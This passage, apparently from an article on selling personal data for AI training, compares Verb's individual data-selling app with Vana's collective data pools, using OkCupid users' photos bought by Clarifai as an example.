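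Users of the data-selling app Verb can exclude particular buyers, but Axios reports that any other company can buy their data, so they are still agreeing to unknown buyers. Few OkCupid users had heard of Clarifai in 2014, so most could not have excluded it by name.

They might also have earned very little. At $1 each, the photos would have cost Clarifai nearly $3 million, and Yahoo had released its Flickr collection for free three months earlier. Sellers would also lose some privacy, because Verb has to track what they do on their phones before they have anything to sell. Verb says it excludes passwords, text messages and health data from its analysis, and its chief executive acknowledges the risk of a breach.

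A start-up called Vana instead asks people to pool their data and decide together which companies may train on it. A pool of OkCupid users could have negotiated with Clarifai, much as the unions did with Google over Spirit's data. Its members would have had to spend time negotiating or pay someone to do it, and a majority could still have accepted a buyer that other members would have refused.
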